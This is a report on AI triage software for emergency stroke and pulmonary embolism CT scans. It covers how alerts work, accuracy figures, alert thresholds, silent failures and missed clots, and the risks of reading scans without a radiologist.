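# AI triage of emergency stroke and pulmonary embolism scans, and what happens without radiologist review

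## Emergency scans for stroke and pulmonary embolism, and who reads them

Emergency CT triage software analyses a CT scan (a stack of X-ray slices through the body) soon after it is taken and alerts doctors if it detects an urgent finding. This report covers three such findings: a blocked artery in the brain, bleeding in or around the brain, and a clot in the arteries of the lung. Normally a radiologist, a physician who specialises in interpreting medical images, reads every such scan and writes a report. At night the radiologist may have a long queue and may be in another building.

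Dorochowicz, Kacała and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 29 studies of four AI products for stroke, sold by Brainomix, Aidoc, RapidAI and Viz.ai. They attribute the software's rapid spread to the need for speed and the limited supply of experienced neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain, during on-call shifts. The benefits and risks to a hospital of leaving out the radiologist depend heavily on the disease, because a wrong result has different consequences for a stroke patient than for a patient with chest pain.

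### Stroke: clot or bleed

A stroke is a sudden loss of brain function caused by a problem with the brain's blood supply. In an ischaemic stroke, a clot blocks an artery. In a brain haemorrhage, a vessel leaks or bursts. Both can cause a weak arm or slurred speech and look the same at the bedside, but a drug that dissolves clots can save a patient with an ischaemic stroke and kill one with a haemorrhage.

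Scanning for a suspected stroke starts with a plain head CT, taken without injected dye, on which fresh blood shows up white. The current American guideline, *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), recommends that hospitals do this scan as fast as they can, for example within 25 minutes of arrival, and rule out bleeding before they treat a clot. Under the guideline, a plain CT is enough for most decisions about clot-dissolving drugs.

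Plain CT shows ischaemic stroke poorly. *Current state and advancements of imaging in acute ischemic stroke* (Al-Salahat, Pirahanchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that even a large area of dying tissue can stay invisible for the first three hours, and that plain CT can miss around 40% of such areas as late as 24 hours. A normal plain CT in a patient with a weak arm therefore suggests a clot or a condition that imitates a stroke, mostly because it rules out a bleed.

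The hospital needs CT angiography (CTA) to see the clot. The technologist, who runs the scanner but does not interpret the images, injects contrast dye into a vein and scans as the dye fills the arteries. A blocked artery appears as a bright line that stops. Doctors mainly look for a large vessel occlusion (LVO), a clot in one of the main brain arteries. Al-Salahat and colleagues report that CTA detects about 91% of LVOs in the arteries feeding the front of the brain, but only about 65% of blockages in medium-sized vessels. Many centres add CT perfusion, which follows the dye through the brain to estimate how much tissue has died and how much doctors could still save. Software has done that calculation for years, and several of the major stroke trials used it to choose patients.

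### Why minutes matter for clot removal

Doctors can often treat a large vessel occlusion (LVO) with thrombectomy, in which they thread a catheter up to the brain and pull the clot out. *A Bayesian conditional probability simulation framework for pre-hospital stroke transport decisions* summarises pooled trials of 1,287 patients, in which doctors had to treat 2.6 patients for one to end up at least one step less disabled on a seven-step scale. But few patients qualify. Prabhakaran and colleagues put the upper estimates at 10% to 15% of people with acute stroke.

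The benefit of thrombectomy shrinks with delay. An often-quoted estimate comes from *Healthy Life-Year Costs of Treatment Speed From Arrival to Endovascular Thrombectomy* (2021), which pooled seven randomised trials and linked each second of delay to 2.2 hours of lost healthy life. At that rate, a scan that waits ten minutes to be read means about 55 days of healthy life lost.

Other estimates of the effect of delay vary considerably. In the pooled trials, each extra hour lowered the odds of a better outcome by 16% among patients whose blood flow doctors had substantially restored. Qiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment time metrics and functional outcomes after endovascular thrombectomy*, followed 288 patients at one Chinese hospital. Three months later, 46% of patients treated within four and a half hours of onset could live independently, compared with 16% of those treated after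 six hours. After the researchers adjusted for age, severity, clot location and similar differences, each hour raised the odds of a worse outcome by 8%, which they call modest.

*Time to Endovascular Treatment and Clinical Outcome in Acute Ischemic Stroke* found a much steeper slope for large vessels, a factor of 0.92 for every 15 minutes, or roughly 0.72 an hour if it compounds. It found no significant effect of time in M2 occlusions, where the clot sits further along a branch, but it included only 94 such patients and could easily have missed an effect. Differences in the mix of patients probably explain some of the disagreement, since nearly a fifth of Qiao's had M2 clots. Saving ten minutes helps a patient with a blocked main artery, but the size of the benefit is less certain than the 2.2-hour figure suggests.

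False alarms also cause problems. A small hospital that suspects an LVO may have to send the patient to a larger one, and Prabhakaran and colleagues warn that needless transfers take people away from their families and burden the receiving hospitals. But the team that removes the clot uses the CTA to plan its route, so a specialist will usually look at the scan behind a false LVO alert before the procedure starts.

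### Pulmonary embolism: often suspected, seldom found

A pulmonary embolism (PE) is a clot, usually from the deep veins of the leg, that lodges in the arteries of the lung. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Pulmonary Embolism Detection*, report a death rate of nearly 30% without treatment and about 2% to 8% with timely anticoagulants (blood thinners). The main symptoms, chest pain and breathlessness, have many other, more common causes. Fewer than 10% of patients evaluated for PE turn out to have one, according to the American *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (Creager, 2026).

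Doctors try to rule out PE in some patients before scanning. They first estimate the patient's risk with a checklist such as the Wells score, which gives points for factors including a swollen leg, a fast pulse and cancer. If the risk is low or intermediate, they measure D-dimer, a substance in the blood that rises when the body breaks down clots. A low value effectively excludes PE. The remaining patients get a CT pulmonary angiogram (CTPA), a CT scan timed for when injected contrast dye fills the lung arteries. A clot shows up as a dark gap in a bright vessel. Under the guideline, a positive CTPA in these patients confirms PE without further tests.

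Even after this filtering, most CTPAs are negative, and the negative share has grown. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* reports that the positive share fell from about 25% in the 2000s to about 5% in the most recent trials, or about twenty scans for each PE found.

Lee and colleagues list lymph nodes, patchy mixing of dye and blood, and scanner artefacts among the things that can look like a clot, and radiologists are sometimes misled too. In *Computed tomographic pulmonary angiography and pulmonary embolism*, an expert panel reviewed 66 positive reports and unanimously rejected five. A false positive can harm the patient because the treatment is a drug that can cause bleeding, and the guideline's initial course lasts three to six months. The patient in *Clot or not?* received full-dose anticoagulant for what turned out to be an unusual connection between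 blood vessels, and had a lung disease that made bleeding especially dangerous. Doctors stopped the treatment after re-examining the images and doing a specially timed scan.

Giving a blood thinner for a pulmonary embolism doesn't require planning a route to the clot, as removing a clot in a stroke does. An emergency doctor can order the first dose within minutes of an alert, even if no specialist has seen the scan.

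### An ordinary night

Suppose a woman of seventy arrives at 2:10 a.m., unable to speak or lift her right arm. The technologist takes a plain head CT and then a CTA. The images go to the hospital's archive, and her case joins the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. The worklist already includes a CTPA of a man with chest pain, an abdominal scan from a car crash and some routine scans from the evening.

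The radiologist opens the woman's scan, checks for blood, follows the arteries, and dictates a report. The turnaround time is the time from the end of the scan to that report. If the report describes an LVO and no bleeding, the treating doctor calls the thrombectomy team or arranges an ambulance to a hospital that has one. Then the radiologist reads the man's CTPA, and his doctor decides whether to give him blood thinners.

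Stroke doctors often do not wait for the radiologist's report. Many small hospitals have no one on site to read scans, and Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that they send scans to a reader elsewhere. In the studies behind that advice, stroke neurologists reading plain CTs remotely agreed with a central panel 95.4% of the time on whether the scan ruled out clot-dissolving drugs and on its main findings. In observational data, the rate of clinically relevant disagreement with neuroradiologists was below 2%. These results cover only plain CT and one treatment decision, so they are weak evidence about CTA and no evidence about CTPA. They do show that a physician other than a radiologist can do the first reading.

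Software can enter this night at several points:

- As the images leave the scanner, a program can analyse a copy. Al-Salahat and colleagues cite an LVO detector that takes 3 minutes 18 seconds on average. It can then send an alert straight to the stroke team.
- On the worklist, it can move the woman's scan above the routine work, or above the man's CTPA.
- On the radiologist's screen, it can mark a suspicious vessel or calculate a score, such as ASPECTS, which counts how many of ten brain regions still look undamaged.
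- After that, it could in principle issue the result itself.

### Types of software

Triage software, which regulators abbreviate to CADt (computer-aided triage and notification), flags a scan with a suspected urgent finding, through an alert and on the worklist, so that somebody sees it sooner. It does not give a diagnosis. Detection software (CADe) marks suspected abnormalities on the image for a reader who is already looking at it. Diagnosis software (CADx) characterises an abnormality, for instance by estimating how likely it is to be disease. Some commercial packages combine several of these functions, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats them as separate kinds of device.

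Reading is autonomous when someone acts on the software's result, or the hospital closes the scan, and no physician has interpreted the images. A triage program is not autonomous just because it is very accurate.

### Measuring accuracy

Four numbers describe how often software is right, and one example illustrates all four. In a hypothetical set of 100 CTPA scans, ten contain a clot. The software flags nine of those ten and nine of the ninety scans without a clot.

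- Sensitivity = flagged scans with disease ÷ all scans with disease = 9 ÷ 10 = 90%.
- Specificity = unflagged scans without disease ÷ all scans without disease = 81 ÷ 90 = 90%.
- Positive predictive value = flagged scans with disease ÷ all flagged scans = 9 ÷ 18 = 50%.
- Negative predictive value = unflagged scans without disease ÷ all unflagged scans = 81 ÷ 82, or about 99%.

Half the alarms from a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity are thus false when 10 of 100 patients have clots, because nine times as many patients have no clot. If 25 of the 100 had clots, as in the 2000s, the program's positive predictive value would be 75%. At today's 5%, it is about 32%. A predictive value measured on a research collection therefore rarely carries over to an emergency department. For example, 163 of the 303 scans that Lee and colleagues used to develop their model contained a clot.

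Concordance, the share of scans on which software and radiologist agree, is different from accuracy. In the example, a program that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect radiologist on 90 scans out of 100. Radiologists also make mistakes, as the five rejected reports show, so some disagreements are the radiologist's error.

### Three meanings of "without radiologist review"

"Without radiologist review" can mean that the alert reaches the treating team before the radiologist has read the scan. The radiologist still reads it, perhaps ten minutes later, and can correct a false alert. The harm from a false alert then depends on what the team has done in the meantime. Calling in the thrombectomy staff is easy to undo, but giving a dose of anticoagulant is not.

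AI triage can also mean that the software decides which scans wait. The radiologist reads every scan, but moving one up the queue moves others down. The main concern is a patient whose clot the software missed, because that scan now waits behind other patients' false alarms.

"Without radiologist review" can also mean that no radiologist ever reads the scan. Another physician, such as a stroke neurologist, may still read it. If nobody does, the AI is reading autonomously. Other diagnoses can then be missed as well as clots. *Clot or not?* cites a study in which CTPA revealed another explanation for the symptoms in 28% of cases. A program built only to find clots would not report pneumonia on the same scan.

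Hospitals now use software on stroke and pulmonary embolism CT scans to alert the treating team before a radiologist reads the scan, and to reorder the radiologist's worklist. No hospital appears to have reported letting software close these cases without a physician reading the scans.

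## How the software turns a scan into an alert

When the technologist finishes the seventy-year-old woman's CTA, the scanner sends a few hundred images to the hospital's archive, the PACS (picture archiving and communication system). The triage software works on a copy, and the originals stay in the archive. The scan appears on the radiologist's worklist whether or not the software has finished.

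Much of the public information about how commercial products work comes from summaries that companies write for 510(k) clearance, the FDA's permission to sell a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The companies also run the tests that the summaries describe. The FDA reviews and publishes the results.

### Copying the scan

Brainomix, a British company, makes a program that detects LVOs. According to Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage LVO*, a copy of the FDA summary, the images go from the scanner or the PACS to a server inside the hospital's network. The server analyses them and sends the result to Brainomix's cloud service, which pushes a notification to a doctor's phone. In Brainomix's tests, the whole process took 86 to 178 seconds.

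The pulmonary embolism program from Aidoc, an Israeli company, removes the patient's identity from the scan files, uploads them to the cloud for analysis and sends any alert back to a desktop application. The July 2024 FDA summary reports an average of 26 seconds for this process, compared with 78 seconds for the previous version. Aidoc timed only scans where the software correctly found a clot, and the figure excludes the wait between the alert arriving and a doctor looking at it.

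### Accepting or rejecting the scan

Medical images come in a standard format called DICOM, and each file has a header with facts such as the type of scan and slice thickness. One visit to the scanner can produce many sets of images, and the software uses the headers to pick the set it was built for. Aidoc's newest programs accept only images whose headers match preset criteria, according to an FDA summary (2026).

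Thick slices blur small vessels into their surroundings. Brainomix tested its LVO program on slices between 0.5 and 1 mm thick. Aidoc allowed slices up to 3 mm thick when testing its pulmonary embolism program, and up to 1.25 mm when testing its program for blocked brain arteries. The FDA (2026) cleared the current version of the blocked-artery program in May.

The timing of the contrast dye also matters. In the hospital where Lee and colleagues developed their pulmonary embolism model, the scanner monitored the main lung artery and started when its brightness reached 100 Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is zero. The researchers then excluded scans in which that artery averaged less than 200, because a clot is hard to distinguish from blood that contains too little dye. Brainomix's test set had a similar gap, with only six of its 308 scans coming from the late phases, when the dye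 has moved on into the veins.

Movement is the other common problem. Aidoc's test of its pulmonary embolism software excluded scans with movement, severe streaks from metal, badly timed dye or incomplete coverage of the chest.

These limits describe only the scans that a company tested. In a working hospital, a product might refuse a blurred scan or might analyse it anyway, with unknown accuracy. Lee and colleagues, who dropped 51 of their original 354 scans, concede that poor scans are especially common in emergency departments. Patients there often cannot hold still or hold their breath, and an unstable circulation upsets the timing of the dye. So the software is probably least well tested on some of the sickest patients.

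Aidoc has started to loosen the exclusions. Its tests of earlier versions excluded scans with motion as well as scans with incomplete coverage. Its test for incidental pulmonary embolism (clots found on scans done for another reason) excluded only scans with incomplete coverage, according to the February 2025 FDA summary, and so did its 2026 test for blocked brain arteries.

### Finding candidate clots and discarding false ones

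FDA summaries rarely describe in detail how the software works. The "algorithm" entry for Aidoc's pulmonary embolism program is "artificial intelligence algorithm with database of images". Lee and colleagues, with the South Korean company Monitor Corporation, published a model that shows one way to build such a program. Each of its two stages is a neural network, a kind of program that learns from labelled examples. Two experienced chest radiologists made the labels by marking the clots on each scan.

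The first network goes through the scan slice by slice and marks every region that might be a clot. It's a variant of U-Net, a design that labels an image pixel by pixel. The developers tuned it to miss as few clots as possible, so it also marks many lookalikes, such as lymph nodes, veins and streaks from dense dye.

The software cuts out a small three-dimensional block around each candidate, and the second network classifies the block as a true clot or a false alarm. The third dimension helps because a lymph node and a clot can look alike on a single slice, as a grey patch next to a bright vessel. Across neighbouring slices, only the clot follows the course of the artery. Lee and colleagues trained this network on equal numbers of real and false candidates so that it would not learn to favour the more common kind. Finally, the software discards candidates smaller than 1,000 cubic millimetres,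 about the volume of a small sugar cube.

Lee and colleagues compared the first stage alone with the full system on scans from their own hospital and on 100 scans from a public collection gathered at five other centres. The specificity figures cover only candidates above the size limit.

| | Own hospital, first stage only | Own hospital, both stages | Other centres, first stage only | Other centres, both stages |
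|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92% | 89% | 96% | 88% |
| Specificity | 80% | 86% | 59% | 84% |
| False candidates per scan | 0.33 | 0.23 | 1.10 | 0.34 |

The results from other centres are the better guide. Lee and colleagues label the results from their own hospital as covering all 303 scans, including 243 they had used to train the model. On unfamiliar scans, the first stage produced more than three times as many false candidates, and the second stage removed 69% of them.

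With the second stage, the system missed six of the 50 patients with clots at other centres, compared with two without it. This difference could be chance (p = 0.125), but sensitivity fell in both sets of scans, and a filter that only removes candidates can never find an extra clot. The missed clots seemed to be mostly small, but the researchers did not sort them by location, so they cannot rule out that the filter also removed some large, dangerous clots.

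Lee and colleagues also tried minimum sizes from 300 to 2,000 cubic millimetres. Raising the minimum cut false candidates from 0.57 to 0.09 per scan, and the reported sensitivity rose from 86% to 93%. Discarding more candidates cannot raise sensitivity if the same patients still count as ill, so patients whose clots were all below the minimum presumably no longer counted as ill. The researchers warn that a smaller clot can be serious in a patient with a weak heart or damaged lungs.

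### Setting the threshold

The network gives each scan a score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be to trigger an alert. StrokeSENS LVO, made by Circle Neurovascular Imaging, is typical. According to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *StrokeSENS LVO*, the algorithm gives a positive or negative result "based on a pre-defined threshold". The doctor never gets the score, so a scan just below the threshold produces the same result as one that scores near zero.

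Lowering the threshold catches more clots and causes more false alarms. Aidoc tested its pulmonary embolism program at five thresholds on the same 499 scans, of which 214 showed a clot. At the most sensitive setting, the program missed one of the 214 and falsely flagged 38 of the other 285. At the least sensitive setting, it missed 30 and falsely flagged five.

The next table applies those rates to 1,000 emergency CTPAs of which 5% show a clot, roughly the share in recent trials.

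| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients with clots missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 99.5% | 86.7% | 0 | 127 |
| More sensitive | 97.7% | 91.9% | 1 | 77 |
| Default | 94.4% | 94.4% | 3 | 53 |
| More specific | 91.6% | 96.5% | 4 | 33 |
| Most specific | 86.0% | 98.2% | 7 | 17 |

The default setting gives 47 true alerts and 53 false ones. Aidoc's summary reports a positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are true) of 75%, but that figure applies to a population in which about 15% of patients have a clot.

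The best alert threshold depends on what happens to scans that don't trigger an alert. If a radiologist reads all of them, a missed clot delays the patient's treatment somewhat, and a hospital might reasonably choose a stricter threshold to give its doctors fewer false alarms. If nobody reads them, a missed clot goes untreated, and only the most sensitive setting would be defensible.

At that setting, doctors would read about 176 flagged scans in every 1,000 and almost no clots would be missed, which makes the case for dropping the radiologist look surprisingly strong. But the uncertainty range around the 99.5% extends down to 97.4%, which would mean about one missed patient per 1,000 scans, and Aidoc's test left out blurred and badly timed scans. The calculation also ignores every diagnosis other than a clot.

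### When no alert arrives

StrokeSENS LVO sends no notification when its result is negative, and the usual workflow continues. This spares doctors messages about normal scans, but it also means they can't distinguish a negative result from no result.

If the technologist saves the woman's CTA under the wrong protocol name, the header no longer matches the filter, the software never analyses the scan, and the stroke doctor gets no alert. The doctor would likewise get no alert if the network had found no clot, the program had rejected the scan for thick slices, or the connection to the cloud had failed. At one hospital, 21.3% of scans for pulmonary embolism went unanalysed.

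A scan may also produce no alert because the product doesn't cover the artery where the clot is. Brainomix's program covers only the end of the internal carotid artery and the first stretch of the middle cerebral artery, the two most familiar sites for an LVO. Even when working correctly, it would not flag a clot in the basilar artery, which feeds the brainstem. Aidoc's program covers the basilar artery and several medium-sized vessels. A doctor who moves between two hospitals would have to know which product each one uses to interpret a missing alert.

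If the software fails to analyse a scan without telling anyone, and a radiologist reads every scan, the patient loses only the time the alert would have saved. The failure is more dangerous when doctors are used to getting alerts within three minutes and take silence as reassurance. In a hospital with no radiologist reviewing the scans, an unanalysed scan would go unread. A hospital can guard against this by comparing the number of scans taken each day with the number analysed, or by asking the vendor for a visible "not analysed" status.

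### Who receives the alert

The hospital decides who receives the alerts. For a suspected LVO, the usual recipient is a neurovascular specialist, who can start arranging a thrombectomy. StrokeSENS LVO emails this specialist a link to the images and puts a notice on the workstation screen. Aidoc's programs show a pop-up in a desktop application and mark the scan for priority on the worklist. Aidoc states that its software does not lower the priority of any scan. Unflagged scans keep their original order, but they wait longer because flagged scans are read first.

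For pulmonary embolism, some hospitals send the alert to a pulmonary embolism response team (PERT), specialists who jointly decide how to treat the more serious cases. Fornell (2022), reporting from a radiology trade show, described apps from Aidoc and Viz.ai that alert the whole team with no human involved, in some cases before the scan has reached the PACS. Team members can open the CT on their phones, scroll through the slices, adjust the brightness and message each other. Aidoc's app also compared measurements of the right and left sides of the heart, which helps estimate how dangerous the embolism is. Aidoc, which has a commercial interest in the claim, told Fornell that only about 25% of pulmonary embolism diagnoses led to a PERT activation, mainly because of poor communication.

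A doctor may use the phone preview only to decide whether to look at the original images. Aidoc's preview is a compressed, low-quality grey image captioned "not for diagnostic use, for prioritization only", and it does not mark the suspected clot. The US definition of triage software excludes products that point to a location in the original image. Under Brainomix's instructions, the doctor must also view the uncompressed images on a diagnostic viewer, examine the patient as appropriate and talk to the treating physician before making any decision about care.

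The app makes those instructions easy to break, because it lets doctors view the whole scan on their phones. A cardiologist at home at 3 a.m. can scroll through a CTPA, see something dark in a bright vessel and order an anticoagulant. Under the clearance, that would be a misuse of the preview, but the software cannot prevent it.

### How widely hospitals use it

Nearly all the figures on adoption come from the companies. In a June press release, Aidoc (2026) reported customers at nearly 2,000 hospitals worldwide and a total of more than 120 million patient cases. Five months earlier, Aidoc (2026) had reported more than 1,600 medical centres and more than 100 million cases. Fornell reported in January 2022, nearly five years ago, that Viz.ai had 900 hospitals.

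These totals cover all of a company's products, so a hospital that uses Aidoc only for broken ribs counts the same as one that uses it for every stroke and pulmonary embolism scan. They also count installations and analysed scans, which don't show how often doctors act on alerts. Still, triage software is clearly in routine use at many hospitals.

### From single findings to foundation models

Until recently, companies built a separate program for each finding, each with its own training images, test and clearance. Aidoc has one for pulmonary embolism on CTPA, another for incidental pulmonary embolism, and a third for clots in the central lung arteries, which the FDA's *Indications for Use* form describes. Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* lists a January 2026 clearance for an Aidoc program that flags brain aneurysms. A hospital that wants broad coverage has to install many such programs, each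 with its own false alarms.

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains once on a broad collection of data and then adapts to many tasks. Aidoc's foundation model is called CARE (Clinical AI Reasoning Engine). An earlier Aidoc program adapted from a foundation model flags only tears in the wall of the aorta. On 7 January 2026 the FDA cleared a CARE program that flags 11 findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, including appendicitis, blocked bowels, kidney stones that block urine flow, injuries to the spleen, liver and kidney, and pelvic fractures. The released version is locked, meaning it does not keep learning from the hospital's scans.

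Aidoc tested each finding on 280 scans from six US sites. Three senior radiologists supplied the correct answers. Sensitivity ranged from 94.0% for obstructing kidney stones to 99.3% for spleen injuries, and specificity from 95.7% for abscesses to 99.3% for large bowel obstruction and kidney injury. An alert took 45 seconds on average. As with the pulmonary embolism program, the summary lists four other thresholds for each finding. At the strictest of them, the program missed 12% of obstructing kidney stones and raised no false alarms.

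About half the test scans for each finding were positive. Fewer are positive in an ordinary emergency department, so a larger share of alerts there will be false. If false alarms for the 11 findings were independent, about 24% of patients with none of these conditions would get at least one false flag. The real share is probably lower, because a confusing scan is likely to trigger several at once.

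In its January press release, Aidoc claims "roughly an order-of-magnitude reduction in false alerts" compared with the best single-condition products. The FDA summary includes no such comparison. The release's average sensitivity of 97% and average specificity of 98% match the FDA's table, but its top sensitivity of 98.5% and top specificity of 99.7% do not.

As of mid-2026, foundation models don't appear to have reached emergency scans for stroke and pulmonary embolism. In March the FDA cleared another CARE program, for chest and abdominal CT, which flags collapsed lungs, fluid around the heart, large aortic aneurysms, and shoulder fractures or dislocations, but not pulmonary embolism. The conclusions of the January and March summaries do describe the programs as tools for incidental pulmonary embolism, apparently because Aidoc reused text from an older document. The program for blocked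 brain arteries that the FDA cleared in May uses the same algorithm as its 2022 version. The new clearance allows it to analyse multiphase CTA, in which the scanner takes several sets of images as the dye passes through.

Aidoc said in January that it expected to extend CARE to all CT and X-ray work within 18 months, or by the summer of 2027. It is also developing a program that drafts chest X-ray reports, but the FDA has not cleared the program.

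One objection to leaving out the radiologist is that a program built to find clots ignores everything else on the scan. Broader coverage would weaken this objection but not remove it, because a scan with no flags may still show something outside the software's fixed list of findings. The list for abdominal CT does not include tumours.

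## Error rates of stroke software

Hospital researchers have run LVO software on their own patients' stroke scans and compared the results with specialists' readings. The software often does worse in these studies than in the companies' tests, mainly because it misses clots in smaller arteries.

### Overall accuracy for LVO

*Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* (Susanti, Cuandra and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 studies covering 10,937 patients and four products: RAPID, Viz LVO, CINA LVO and JLK LVO. Ten of the studies were retrospective. Neuroradiologists usually provided the reference standard, the reading treated as correct. Pooled sensitivity was 87% and pooled specificity 95%, so the software missed about one large vessel occlusion in eight and raised a false alarm for about one in twenty patients without one.

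Sensitivity ranged from 52% to 98% across individual studies. Susanti and colleagues estimated that 98% of the variation in overall accuracy between studies reflected real differences rather than chance (I² = 98%). They compared products, types of AI and regions, but none of these explained the variation. The uncertainty range for the pooled sensitivity, 76% to 93%, applies only to the average, so a hospital that installs one of these products could easily get a figure outside it.

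Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as an LVO. *AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke on CT angiography* (2023) tested Viz LVO in the Mount Sinai hospital network on 1,822 consecutive CTAs from suspected strokes in 2019 and 2020, with radiologists' readings as the reference. Sensitivity was 93.8% for clots at the top of the internal carotid artery and in M1, the first stretch of the middle cerebral artery. When the researchers also counted clots in M2, the branches just beyond M1, sensitivity fell to 74.6%. The meta-analysis lists the higher figure.

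The meta-analysis also contains at least one mistake. It gives 76% as the sensitivity of CINA LVO in an early test, *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, which reported 98.1%. The wrong figure was probably copied from the row above, which gives 76% for the same product in another study. For a British study of RAPID, the meta-analysis gives 52%, whereas *Current Stroke Solutions Using Artificial Intelligence* gives 92.3%, and one of the two figures is presumably a misreading. These discrepancies may make the software look worse than it is, while the choice of the higher Mount Sinai figure makes it look better. The pooled 87% is therefore only a rough central estimate.

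Susanti and colleagues report a pooled negative likelihood ratio of 0.14, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.25, which means a negative result cuts the odds of an LVO about sevenfold. A ratio of 1 would mean that a negative result didn't change the odds. They also conclude that the software is poor at ruling out an LVO because the ratio was not statistically significant, but the significance test they quote probably tested something else, such as whether the studies differed from one another. Their advice that a radiologist or neurologist should review negative scans is still sensible, because the software misses one clot in eight.

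### A thousand suspected strokes

Suppose the software analyses CTAs from 1,000 patients with suspected stroke, and 100 of them have an LVO. At the pooled accuracy, the results are:

| | LVO | No LVO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 87 | 45 | 132 |
| No alert | 13 | 855 | 868 |

Of the 132 alerts, 87 (66%) are correct. Of the 868 patients without an alert, 13 (1.5%) have an LVO. The second figure is low partly because 90% of all the patients have no LVO.

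As with pulmonary embolism, both percentages change with the share of patients who have a clot. If 300 of the 1,000 had an LVO, 88% of alerts would be correct, but 5.5% of the unflagged patients would have a clot. At Mount Sinai, only 142 of the 1,822 scans showed a clot in the arteries that the researchers scored. The published rates imply about 106 correct alerts and 150 false ones, so about 41% were correct. Specificity there was 91%, four points below the pooled figure. Because so few scans showed a clot, that difference produced many of the false alarms.

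The estimate of 13 missed clots out of the 100 is also uncertain. Across the range for pooled sensitivity, the software would miss between 7 and 24.

### Where the missed clots are

Most of the clots that stroke software misses are beyond M1, the first segment of the middle cerebral artery. *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection* (Ha, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compared two products on the same scans from 176 consecutive patients with suspected stroke at a South Korean emergency department. Two neuroradiologists, each with 15 years' experience, identified 53 large vessel occlusions (LVOs) by consensus, without seeing the software's results. JLK employs some of the researchers.

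*Evaluation of CINA® LVO artificial intelligence software* found an even sharper drop beyond M1 in its Swedish test. The table compares these results with Mount Sinai's and with those of a head-to-head test of RAPID and CINA LVO in 263 American patients, which Susanti and colleagues include.

| Product and setting | M1 clots found | M2 clots found |
|---|---|---|
| Viz LVO, Mount Sinai | 93% | 49% |
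| RAPID, US hospital | 91% | 80% |
| CINA LVO, same US hospital | 87% | 30% |
| CINA LVO, Sweden | 87% | 13% near M1, 0% further out |
| RAPID CTA, South Korea | 94% | 40% |
| JLK LVO, South Korea | 100% | 30% |

The South Korean M2 figures come from about ten patients, so the difference between 40% and 30% is one clot. In an earlier multicentre study, JLK LVO detected 69% of M2 clots. That study included only patients with confirmed ischaemic stroke, which may have made detection easier.

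The two products in South Korea work differently. RAPID CTA applies a rule to the amount of dye-filled vessel on each side of the brain. At the setting Ha and colleagues used, it gives a positive result if one side has less than 60% of the other's amount. JLK LVO is a neural network trained on scans from 2,045 patients. Yet each product missed nine of the 53 LVOs, a sensitivity of 83%. Both missed six of the same patients, all of whom had clots in M2.

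Ha and colleagues examined each of these scans to find out why. The software relies heavily on missing dye beyond the clot, but the vessels there look nearly normal if the clot is short or if blood reaches them through collaterals (neighbouring arteries that can supply the same tissue). The researchers suspect that the CTA itself limits detection more than the algorithms do. Both programs analysed only the first of three sets of images, taken when the dye was at its peak. *Diagnosis of Ischemic Stroke* says that later images can help human readers with the same problem, so software that uses all three sets might miss fewer clots.

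False alarms, 13 from RAPID CTA and five from JLK LVO, had more varied causes. The most recognisable was a severely narrowed artery that still let blood through, which is more common in Asian than in Western populations. Others were vessel spasm, unusual anatomy, too little dye, and metal coils or stents from earlier treatment. Experts could not explain five of RAPID's 13 false alarms. Four of the 53 "true" LVOs were old blockages in patients who were not having an acute ischaemic stroke. The study counts an alert for one of these as correct, but the patient has no fresh clot to remove.

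Moving the threshold helps only a little. With a looser setting, RAPID CTA would have found about four more of the 53 clots and raised about ten more false alarms among the 123 other patients. JLK LVO would have raised about 20 more false alarms for a similar gain.

The software can miss every clot in two other places. The Swedish researchers found that CINA LVO detected 84% of clots at the fork where the internal carotid artery divides, but none of the clots that sat just below the fork and left it open. It also found none of the blockages in the back of the brain, which its developers had not trained it to detect. Susanti and colleagues estimated that there is roughly one blockage there for every five in the front. RAPID CTA and JLK LVO don't cover the back of the brain either, so Ha and colleagues left those blockages out of their count. A radiologist reading the same scan is responsible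 for the whole brain. At Mount Sinai, the radiologists identified 190 blockages, 48 more than the researchers used to score the software.

### Which of these clots doctors would remove

A clot missed in M2 matters most if doctors would have removed it. Blockages in medium-sized arteries, including many in M2, cause 25% to 40% of ischaemic strokes, and the use of thrombectomy for them is debated. Mansour, Ossama and colleagues (2026), in *MeVO*, review the randomised trials, three of which (DISTAL, ESCAPE-MeVO and DISCOUNT) found no improvement in patients' recovery and some evidence of harm. In ESCAPE-MeVO, 41.6% of thrombectomy patients had little or no disability afterwards, against 43.1% of those who had only medical treatment. DISCOUNT stopped early, and its patients had worse results after thrombectomy.

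A fourth trial, ORIENTAL-MeVO, found a benefit from thrombectomy this year. It enrolled 563 patients at 48 Chinese hospitals, all with a score of at least 6 on the NIHSS, a 42-point scale of stroke severity. After 90 days, 58.6% of the thrombectomy group could live independently, compared with 46.6% of the others. Mansour and colleagues think the trial found a benefit because its patients had more severe strokes, whereas many in the neutral trials had mild ones. They still consider routine thrombectomy in these arteries unjustified. Yang, Zhao and Sun (2026), in *Evidence, strategies, and pathways for thrombectomy in medium vessel occlusion stroke*, add that DISTAL excluded clots in the dominant (larger) M2 branch, where treatment may help most.

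The American guideline makes the same distinction. Its condensed edition, Guideline Central's *AHA/ASA Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke 2026* (2026), does not recommend thrombectomy for the smaller M2 branch or for arteries further out. It calls thrombectomy reasonable, with uncertain benefit, for a clot in the first part of the dominant M2 branch within six hours, if the stroke is at least moderately severe. The guideline's main literature search ended in 2024, well before ORIENTAL-MeVO, so the next edition may go further. For the basilar artery, at the back of the brain, Prabhakaran and colleagues already strongly recommend thrombectomy within 24 hours for patients with severe symptoms.

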